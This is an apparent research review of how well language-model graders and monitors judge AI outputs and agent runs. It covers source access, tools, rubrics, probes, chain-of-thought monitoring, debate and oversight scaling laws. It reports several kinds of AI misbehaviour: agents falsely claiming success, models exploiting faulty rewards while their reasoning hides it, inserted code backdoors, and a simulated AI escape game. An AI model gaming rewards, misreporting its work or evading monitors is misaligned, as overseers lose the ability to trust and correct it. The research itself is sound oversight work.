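Kumar and colleagues built a much simpler checker, whose performance depended heavily on the task. It used a small model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another, and arranged the estimates in a graph linking claims to evidence. On answers that stayed close to their source, it found 93% of the marked errors, against 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their source, it flagged nearly everything and scored 0.522, close to guessing. The checker had the full evidence in both tasks, but only the summaries required it to recognise the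 same fact in different words.

Language models had a similar difficulty with long material. On summaries of long documents, showing the grader the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In two sets of translations out of English, adding the source sentence lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points, perhaps because it drew the grader's attention to meaning in a language it reads less well. The source helped most with errors that nobody could detect from the output alone, and on average it hurt slightly when the output already contained all the evidence.

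The study is a preprint by three employees of the company Hosho. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable claims. They tested 81, of which 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 came out in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from a theory of control systems failed, but the basic contrast between graders with and without the source held up. Outsiders cannot yet verify that the predictions came before the results. No person audited the automatic scoring either, and some of the other measurements depend on the scoring method. Giving the grader the source raises the share of marked errors it finds by 26 percentage points under one method of matching complaints to errors, but slightly lowers it under a stricter method. The two main comparisons avoid this problem because they use the datasets' own labels and scoring rules.

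### Which material helps

Many developers already have a correct answer to each training question and could show the grader that answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries, using a correct human-written summary as the reference.

| What the grader read besides the summary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 0.552 |
| The article | 0.769 |
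| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 |

Showing the grader the reference alone did not help, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. A news story has many acceptable summaries, which differ in the facts they include. When a correct sentence covered something the reference left out, the grader tended to mark it unsupported, even when the supporting article was also provided. This may be because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

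The result reversed on questions with one correct answer. The grader scored 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background material and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. But the grader with the reference also caught slightly more of the wrong answers.

Mathematics problems also have one correct answer, and Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, used reference solutions to them in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason in 18 languages, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and the grader compared every pair. Each response earned a reward equal to the fraction of its seven comparisons that it won, plus separate rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language. The grader could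 read an English reference solution that the policy never saw, so the grader had information the policy lacked, the reverse of the usual asymmetry.

The reference raised the grader's accuracy from 76.4% to 85.8% when one response had correct reasoning and a correct final answer and the other had neither. To test the grader's judgement of reasoning separately, Sutawika and colleagues combined reasoning from some responses with answers from others. When both answers were wrong, the reference raised the grader's accuracy at picking the sound reasoning from 46.5%, slightly below chance, to 59.9%. When both answers were right, the reference lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 77.2%, possibly because the matching answers distracted the grader from the flawed steps.

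These gains led to only a small improvement in the policy. Averaged over four tests, the model trained with the reference-reading grader scored 64.6%, against 63.5% for the model whose grader had no reference. The improvement was largest on the harder of the two mathematics tests, and one of the two tests outside mathematics got slightly worse. Both training runs also rewarded correct final answers directly, so a better grader could make less difference than if it had been the only source of reward.

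A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so a reference solution adds usable information in the same way the two primes did for the encryption key. It gives the grader the result of work the grader might not have managed alone, and so compensates for low ability. A reference summary cannot do this, because the facts that determine whether another summary is accurate are in the article.

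Irrelevant material made graders flag more supposed errors without making them more accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the grader the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Even the user's question could mislead a grader. On one dataset, a grader without the background material flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. Seeing the question may have led the grader to come up with its own answer and reject any other, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

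A grader may not need the full source. When shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the grader found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when shown the full source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the threshold that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. Asking the grader to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

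This is encouraging for long agent logs, but it probably depends on the type of error. In the payment example, selecting log lines that resemble the claim "all tests pass" would include the skipped test. The locking error can be seen only by relating several distant lines, none of which resembles the claim, so the same method could easily leave it out.

### A full log and the instruction to check it

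Mohammadi's customer-support experiment compared a grader that saw only the reply with one that saw every step. The second grader was also told to check each step, so the two differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw. A follow-up separated these differences by testing each view with each instruction, using the same 14-billion-parameter model throughout.

Without the agent's steps, the grader could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, whatever its instruction. When it saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged runs with these faults 69 percentage points more often than the matching fault-free runs. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points. Under the reply-only instruction, the grader still caught serious faults, such as a refund of the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up an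 order twice instead of reading the refund policy.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar split in 166 answers. Showing the grader the source accounted for the increase in errors found, while showing it a statement of the requirements accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms. They found this split after a broader prediction had failed, so it is weaker evidence than Mohammadi's planned comparison.

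One type of fault remained hard to detect even when the grader could see everything. Mohammadi added an invented statement to some replies, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when no step in the log had cancelled anything. The grader that checked each step flagged one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In many of the missed cases, it discussed the reply and still reported that the agent had followed the procedure. Adding an instruction to judge the reply, with all the steps visible, helped only slightly. Comparing the reply with the log takes little skill, so the grader may have lacked attention more than ability, but this experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

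The 8-billion-parameter grader, which had flagged every fault-free run, was better at locating faults than at deciding whether a run had one. In 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged, it named the exact step where Mohammadi had inserted the fault. The grader had extracted useful information from the log, but a reward based on its yes-or-no verdict would not have included it.

Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. When the same model was shown every step and told to check them, it flagged 6 of the 13 failures and 4 of the other 47 episodes. When it read only the request and reply, it flagged 11 of the failures but also 18 of the other episodes. In the seven failures that the step-checking grader missed,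 the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The numbers are small, and the model was grading its own work, but the results suggest that a perfect score on artificial faults is weak evidence of how a grader will perform in practice.

### Graders that can inspect the environment

A complete log covers what the agent saw and did, but a grader with tools can also check things the agent never checked, such as whether the edited file opens or what a database table now contains. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such access in *AJ-Bench*, using 155 tasks and 516 agent runs in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each run to restore its final state and let the grader inspect the result. For web research, the grader could search the web itself.

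Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Both scores without tools are below the 66.7 that a grader would get by accepting every run in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Tools helped most with presentations, where the two graders gained 31 and 25 points, and least with one type of database, where they gained 2 and 6. This may be because a log of database commands already shows most of what the commands did, while a list of clicks shows little about how a slide looks.

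Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. This is true of DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 77.3 with tools, the highest score in the main comparison. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Unlike in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a stronger grader could make up for missing access, probably because the run itself already contained much of the evidence. A grader that sees only an answer, and not the passage it contradicts, has no comparable evidence to work with, however strong it is.

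A grader with tools also has to decide what to inspect and when it has seen enough. Shi and colleagues found that allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction improved its scores in every area they tested, with most of the gain in the early rounds. More reasoning helped less consistently: GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with its reasoning mode on or off. Because the amount of information a grader obtains depends on how well it searches, it is hard to say how much of the benefit of tools comes from information alone.

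### When a system acts on the feedback

Wrong verdicts matter more when they change what a model does. Kumar and colleagues tested this by sending a grader's criticisms back to the model that wrote the output, which then revised it. This was not reinforcement learning, because the model's weights did not change, but it shows how a grader's errors can affect a model's later output. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct before and after one revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

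| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Feedback from a grader without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Feedback from a grader with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| No feedback, only a request to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact feedback from a program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

In the instruction-following test, feedback from the grader without the material led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that it had already met. A bare request to revise led it to fix 98 and break 56. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds of the grader's feedback.

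The drop from 84% to 70% somewhat exaggerates the risk in ordinary use, because this grader could not see the instruction at all. In a more realistic version, the grader saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements on length, format and wording, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. For question answering, the grader saw the question and lacked only the background material. Its feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, close to the 3.0-point loss after a bare request to revise.

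Having the material prevented most of this harm, but whether the feedback helped depended on the grader. With the material, Gemini 2.5 Flash's feedback improved instruction following by about 4 points and question answering by about 1, but made arithmetic 2 points worse. Only about a fifth of its complaints about arithmetic were correct, even though it could read the problems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it, the feedback improved instruction following by 7 points, question answering by 16 and arithmetic by 6. Both graders had the same material, so this difference comes from the graders themselves. The two had been almost indistinguishable on the 1,100 supported and unsupported claims.

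### The agent's written reasoning

Current models usually write a chain of thought before they act or answer. Strict information parity would include showing the grader this text, because the policy produced it. Seeing it could also reduce the difference in ability between the policy and the grader. A grader that cannot find the locking error in the payment code may still understand the agent's note that the lock opens too early and that the test will not catch it. The reasoning then works like the reporter in the vault example, but with no guarantee that it is honest or complete.

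Mohammadi cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors that read the reasoning could far outperform those that read only actions and outputs. A monitor here is a model that looks for misbehaviour in a run, and its findings need not affect the reward.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several studies in which training a model against a monitor made its reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. An example with invented rewards shows why this can happen. Suppose a coding agent has skipped a test and failed its task. Admitting the failure earns 0.2. Falsely claiming success earns 0 if the reasoning mentions the skipped test, because the grader reads it and rejects the claim, but earns 1 if the reasoning leaves the test out. Training will make false claims that omit the test more common even if the agent never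 plans to conceal anything, because the algorithm reinforces whichever false claims happen to come with uninformative reasoning.

If the grader cannot read the reasoning, a false claim earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions the skipped test. Training may still encourage false claims, but it does not directly favour leaving the skipped test out of the reasoning. A separate monitor can then read the reasoning and alert the developer. A developer may therefore choose against full information parity, accepting a less informed grader and perhaps a higher false positive rate, to keep a source of evidence that training has not taught the policy to distort.

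OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* describes chain-of-thought monitors as a key defence and says the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that the reasoning stays informative. It also discloses that some graders had accidentally scored the reasoning, which affected models already released. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which it wrote after discussions with OpenAI staff. The incident shows that withholding reasoning from a grader takes some care, because a full transcript includes the reasoning unless someone removes it.

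The policy's reasoning may be uninformative even if no grader has ever read it. Yan and Hewitt trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a correct program but rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. The reward depended only on the output. By the end of training, the models exploited the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the intended reward. A monitor that read the instruction and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the exploits. The models' reasoning still discussed the task as written, for instance how to stay within the word limit, while their responses ran up to three times over it.

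The monitor in that experiment could have caught the long responses by counting words, so the result is about how much the reasoning reveals, not whether the misbehaviour was detectable. The rewards were also more perverse than most developers would use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not appear to make reasoning meaningfully less informative, and that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. These findings and the experiment's result could all be right if ordinary training rewards conflict with instructions only occasionally.

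Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the policy's reasoning more informative without showing it to the grader. They gave another language model examples of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added that description to the policy's instructions during training. The policy began to mention the faulty reward in its reasoning, for example writing that it needed to produce a buggy solution. On average, their two measures of how well a monitor could detect the problem rose by 24 and 42 percentage points.

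## Graders that have the evidence and still misjudge it

A grader can read a complete log and still accept a forbidden action recorded in it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model grader with the paper's own grading pipeline, which uses rule-based checks wherever a rule is possible. Both graded agents that handled email, calendars, support tickets and similar work in simulated services. The language-model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. Over more than 2,000 runs by five agent models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations and 15 of the 118 robustness failures that the pipeline found.

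A safety violation is an action that the task forbids unless some condition is met. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people with that name. Writing to any of them without asking which one is meant is a violation. The pipeline finds violations by comparing the agent's tool calls and the services' audit logs with a list of forbidden actions. A robustness failure occurs when a tool returns a temporary error and the agent never gets a successful response from that type of tool afterwards.

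Ye and colleagues then gave the grader the complete audit logs as well.

| What the grader read | Safety violations missed (of 27) | Robustness failures missed (of 118) | False alarms (of 50 clean cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grading code | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Transcript, grading code and audit logs | 12 | 16 | 2 |

The grader missed the same 12 safety violations both times. It had the transcript, so Ye and colleagues' term for its grading, "trajectory-opaque", is misleading. It still lacked snapshots of the environment after each run, but those are not needed to apply the safety rules. The grader therefore had all the evidence needed to catch the 12 violations, and more information of the same kind made no difference.

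These counts are small. A standard 95% interval for 12 misses out of 27 is about 28% to 63%, and the 12 misses came from only six families of tasks. When Ye and colleagues added nine more agent models, the grader missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39%, so the problem was not limited to the original five models.

The comparison also counts only violations that the pipeline found. Two doctoral students in computer science reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the pipeline on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases. They also found problems in 2 of 50 cases that both systems had passed, so the pipeline misses some violations too.

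All of these comparisons used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, so they do not show whether a stronger grader would have caught the 12 violations. Stronger models were available. As an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71% of the general tasks on all three attempts, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ye and colleagues tried other graders on a separate set of dialogue tasks, but only to check whether a grader favoured models from its own family.

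Gemini 3 Flash did much better when it judged one criterion at a time. On 100 criteria, such as the quality of a written summary, chosen at random from the general tasks, it gave the same score as human reviewers 96 times. Many of those criteria were probably easy, but the result suggests that judging a whole run at once may cause some of the errors.

### When the grader cannot do the task

A grader may accept a wrong answer because it could not have found the right one. To examine this, Lin and colleagues split questions by whether the grader had answered them correctly itself. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged other models' answers with an F1 score of 91 on questions it had answered correctly and 35 on the rest. All 11 graders judged better on the questions they had answered correctly.

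Much of this gap may come from differences in the answers being judged. Questions that the grader answers correctly tend to be easier, so other models get them right more often too. F1 in this test measures how well the grader identifies right answers. If 80% of the answers to one set of questions were right, but only 20% of the answers to another, a grader that accepted every answer would score an F1 of 89 on the first set and 33 on the second.

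To allow for this, Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation behind their finding that solving and judging a question are only weakly related. For each question, let G be 1 if the grader answered it correctly, J be 1 if its verdict on the other model's answer was correct, and A be 1 if that answer was right; otherwise each is 0. With r for ordinary correlation, the partial correlation is

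r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

The formula removes the linear effect of A. The result was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 grader-dataset combinations and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. At 0.3, one ability accounts for only 9% of the remaining variation in the other.

The most informative cases are wrong answers to questions that the grader had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only around 60% of these wrong answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did considerably better, so this weakness varies between models.

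Lin and colleagues also showed each grader its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. Part of that increase is automatic, because a grader that compares answers with its own will usually judge correctly when its own is right. On MMLU Pro, the reference improved judging only for graders that could answer more than half the questions. Greater ability therefore helps more when the prompt makes the grader use it.

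### Details that the grader overlooks

The grading code for the safety cases in *Claw-Eval* listed the forbidden actions, so the grader did not have to do the agent's task. It only had to find one of those actions in the transcript and check whether its condition had been met. Ye and colleagues suggest that a language model cannot reliably apply such a rule over a long context. The grader missed 44% of safety violations, which can look like ordinary tool calls, but only 13% of robustness failures, which often leave a visible error code. This difference fits their explanation.

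However, they did not vary transcript length while keeping the violation the same, so they did not isolate the effect of length. They also observed that the grader sometimes rationalised the agent's behaviour. In those cases it had probably detected the action but justified it, so a shorter transcript might not have helped.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a more controlled test of how graders read agent logs. It takes a correct trajectory and damages a copy in one of nine ways, such as changing the value of a tool argument, inserting a call to an invented tool, altering a tool's result or cutting the run off halfway. The grader compares the two versions and should prefer the original. In one variant, the damaged copy repeats steps unnecessarily, which tests whether the grader prefers a longer log.

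KC reports no results for these trajectories, so it does not show how often graders miss a wrong argument or an invented tool. Its results cover text answers damaged by removing sentences, changing numbers and similar edits. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the original English answer to the damaged one about 82% of the time, but it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 63% of pairs. Both orders contain the same evidence, so missing information cannot explain the reversals. These figures are rough because they come from only ten original answers per language.

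Kumar and colleagues found only a modest loss from irrelevant documents, but their graders were comparing text with a source, not looking for one bad action among many tool calls. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by inserting the same forbidden action into logs of increasing length. If the grader caught it in the short logs and missed it in the long ones, length would be the cause.

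### Changing only the rubric

Poor instructions are another possible cause, and they are relatively easy to change. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) changed only the grader's rubric, the written criteria it applies. They used simulated airline and retail service desks, where a program determines success by comparing the final database with the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B served as both agent and grader, so neither side had greater general ability.

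The search began with a generic rubric. The grader scored a small batch of runs with known outcomes. A model then read the runs the grader had misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric. A new version stayed in the pool if it did at least as well as the best earlier version on separate validation runs. After 208 verdicts, the best rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had fulfilled the request and whether its tools had returned errors.

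On 62 new runs, 52 of which had failed, the grader's false positives fell from 9 with the old rubric to 6 with the new one. That is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, and the new rubric's verdict was correct each time. If chance decided which rubric was correct on each of those runs, all three would favour the same rubric one time in four. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence of a general improvement.

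In one of the three runs, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The grader passed this run under the generic rubric and failed it under the new one. The failing verdict was correct, but the main criterion the grader cited was successful authentication, which has little to do with a wrong payment amount, so its reading of the log is doubtful.

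Under either rubric, the grader recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. In the earlier notation for honest reward, t was 0.2 under both rubrics, and f fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with the new rubric. With R = 1, the partial credit for admitting failure would have to lie between 0.17 and 0.20 under the generic rubric, or between 0.12 and 0.20 under the new one. The new range is wider, but ten successes are too few to estimate an acceptance rate for setting a reward.

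Longer instructions were not always better. When Quinn and colleagues added four labelled examples to the generic rubric instead of rewriting it, false positives rose from 9 to 17. On a set of online shopping tasks, the rewritten rubric reduced false positives only from 23 to 22 among 47 failures. Gemini 3 Flash missed 12 violations even though it had the exact safety rules in program code.

### Information that does not reach the verdict

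A grader may also represent useful information internally that its verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They trained the probes to predict which of two answers people preferred and left the grader itself unchanged.

Fifty graders were tested on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. Their verdicts agreed with human labels 46% of the time, slightly below chance, even after averaging over both presentation orders. The probes agreed 85% of the time.

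The probes could have achieved much of this by detecting length. The better answer in this benchmark is usually shorter, so always choosing the shorter one scores 80%. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear influence of nine surface features, including length and position, the retrained probes scored 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Some useful information therefore remained that these features did not explain.

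This does not establish that the graders reached the right answer internally and then gave the wrong one, because a probe learns from human labels which internal features matter on a particular benchmark, and the grader has no such guidance. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that editing activations could change the verdict, but they leave open whether the grader normally uses the information a probe extracts. When they removed the internal direction associated with length bias, the bias disappeared but agreement with human labels did not improve.

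The lost information can affect training. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from LLMBar, using three sets of labels. The policy agreed with human preferences on 46% of test pairs when trained on a grader's verdicts, 79% with a probe's labels and 83% with human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the probe itself needed human labels.

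The probes' advantage mostly disappeared where surface features were a poor guide to quality. On JudgeBench, probes scored 54.8% and order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. Probes also gave no advantage on two tests where graders scored a single answer against a rubric. Grading an agent's run usually resembles those tests more than a choice between two chat answers, so a probe may not help much when a grader misses a forbidden tool call.

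### How oversight changes with the ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They gave each side an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. If the overseer has rating E_G at a task and its opponent has E_H, the overseer wins with probability

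p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which may improve faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues represented general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They modeled a game rating as flat until general ability reaches the minimum needed to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part is the improvement in game rating for each point of general ability.

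In their three-round debate game, judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four question sets, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. On the remaining set, both were mostly flat. So more capable judges usually did better, and more capable debaters did not generally make the judge's task harder, perhaps because the two debaters' skills offset each other. However, the judge could not read the article behind a question, so the results reflect a difference in information as well as any difference in ability. Each set also had only 20 questions.

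A second game is closer to grading a coding agent with the evidence in view. A model altered a program so that it still passed its tests but gave the wrong output for one chosen input. The overseer read the whole altered program, without comments, and judged whether it contained a backdoor. Overseers' ratings rose only slightly with general ability. Their opponents' ratings rose steeply, but only because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. When a backdoor did work, the ability of the model that wrote it made no clear difference to whether the overseer noticed it. Engels and colleagues note that these backdoors were often obvious to people, so ability might matter more with subtler ones.

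They also estimated how often a chain of checks would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked a stronger one still, until the last model was 400 points above the first. Every check must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Using the best number of steps for each game, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about finding a hidden enemy), 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

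The debate figure is less impressive than it seems, because a judge can win half the time by guessing, and the estimate levels off near 50% as the gap grows. All four figures are also extrapolations. The tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

### Which failures need a stronger grader

A program is usually the simplest remedy when someone can write the failure as a rule. In the payment example, a text search would find the skipped test, even in a long log. Likewise, giving a calculator to a grader that accepts a wrong sum would help more than adding parameters. But rules cover only what their writers anticipate. Ye and colleagues wrote forbidden-action rules for 86 of their 300 tasks, and a policy in training may find a harmful action that no rule matches.

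A better rubric is worth trying when the grader can recognise a fault when directed to it, such as a booking error followed by a claim of success. Quinn and colleagues used 111 runs with known outcomes to develop and select their rubric, which is little work if it will then grade thousands of runs. If a grader can answer the question itself but still accepts wrong answers, having it compare them with its own answer may be enough.

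The locking error in the payment code is a stronger case for a more capable grader, because no simple rule describes it. Still, a tool that replays the requests in different orders might find the duplicate charge with less compute. A developer can test whether the grader lacks the ability to find the error by showing it only the relevant lines and asking whether a second request could run before the commit. If it then finds the error, better selection of evidence or a more specific question may be enough. If it still accepts the fix, the developer needs a stronger grader or a tool that does the reasoning for it.

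## Debate experiments with hidden and with visible evidence

An opponent's arguments could help a grader that has the full log but cannot interpret it. In most early debate experiments, however, the debaters could quote from evidence that the grader could not see, so the grader lacked information rather than ability.

### A story the grader cannot read

Debate researchers usually take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts. They mostly use its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). People who had read a whole story wrote multiple-choice questions about it. Others tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to look at the story. The researchers select hard questions, which everyone with unlimited time got right and most people with 45 seconds got wrong.

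Each debate uses the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers considered most plausible. Two debaters read the story and each defends one answer. The grader sees only their arguments and quotations, and the software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text. The setup imitates a layperson choosing between two experts. Because the stories are fictional and little known, general knowledge is rarely enough to identify the correct answer.

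In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies in which people debated QuALITY questions, for one round in the first study and two in the second. Neither format significantly improved graders' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and graders. The grader could question the debaters and decided when to stop. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed no more than 1.8% of an average story. Graders chose the right answer in 84% of debates. In consultancy, where a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong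 one otherwise, they chose it 74% of the time, even though consultancies ran longer and revealed more of the story.

Michael and colleagues deducted points from graders for every extra round, because debaters with unlimited rounds could quote the entire story, and the grader would then know as much as the debaters.

In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while 52% of consultancy errors came from the expert keeping the relevant evidence out of view. More skilled experts should make the first problem rarer and the second more common. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts did not bring out these skills.

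### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues got better results by selecting the most persuasive arguments. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of the model chose the one most likely to convince a grader that had not read the story. Debates lasted three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo grader and of 21 human graders.

| What the grader had | Model grader | Human graders |
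|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story, no debate | 92.5% | about 89% |

The last human figure comes from different people, who answered a broader set of hard questions with access to the story. It is probably too low for the questions used here.

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model grader that had only the question and one that had the story. But giving the model the story worked better than any debate. A developer who can show the grader the agent's log should therefore do so, though these results don't show whether adding a debate would help further.

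The model grader became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Selection for persuasiveness helped a debater more when it was defending the right answer, perhaps because the story contained better quotations for that side. A consultant had no opponent, so it could choose misleading quotations and nobody would supply the ones it had left out.

The grader's ability mattered even though the main obstacle was missing information. Given the same debates, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Rounds after the second significantly lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, although they gave it more evidence, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high. A hidden-passage experiment therefore measures the grader's ability as well as the effect of missing information, because graders differ in how much they can extract from the same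 quotations.

### Quotations, arguments and rebuttals

In these experiments, a debater gives the grader evidence, explains it and rebuts the opponent. If the grader already has the full record, it can benefit only from the explanations, the rebuttals and the debater's choice of what to point out.

Khan and colleagues varied what the debaters could present, which was usually both arguments and quotations. The grader was less accurate when it saw only arguments, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily, and much more accurate when it saw only quotations. In a survey of 16 human graders, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. When human graders chose wrongly, the debater on the right side had used evidence poorly in 67% of cases and had failed to answer its opponent adequately in 26%.

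Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the value of rebuttal more directly. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to win debates and, separately, consultancies. The grader was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts. They compared four protocols on 433 QuALITY questions.

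| Protocol | What the grader reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer in a separate session, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, each with a second speech that can reply to the other side | 77% |

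Grader accuracy is nine points higher with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points appear without any rebuttal. The grader does better when it is given evidence for both answers, and better again when it can compare them side by side. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, were also as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that exposure to information influenced the grader more than refutation did.

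The last two points may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants had received different training. Debate training roughly doubled the number of quoted words in the model's speeches and raised the grader's accuracy by 4 points. Consultancy training did not improve accuracy, and it reduced quotation, though this trend was barely significant. An opponent may therefore be useful during training because unsupported claims look worse beside well-supported ones.

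Rebuttal could still be useful despite these results. A model with 8 billion parameters may be poor at it, and Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to rebut each other well or the grader failed to benefit. Questions about a story also offer less scope for rebuttal than a proof or a locking argument, where one party has to explain exactly which step fails.

### Weaker graders with nothing hidden

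Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the debaters and the grader had the same material. GPT-4 debated questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the weaker Claude 2 graded the debates. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone, and the researchers suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough. When GPT-4 was both debater and grader, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks.

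The debaters may be partly responsible for the poor results. Models told to defend a wrong answer to this kind of question often conceded or admitted an error in their own solution. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively, so debate had little chance of helping, however capable the grader was.

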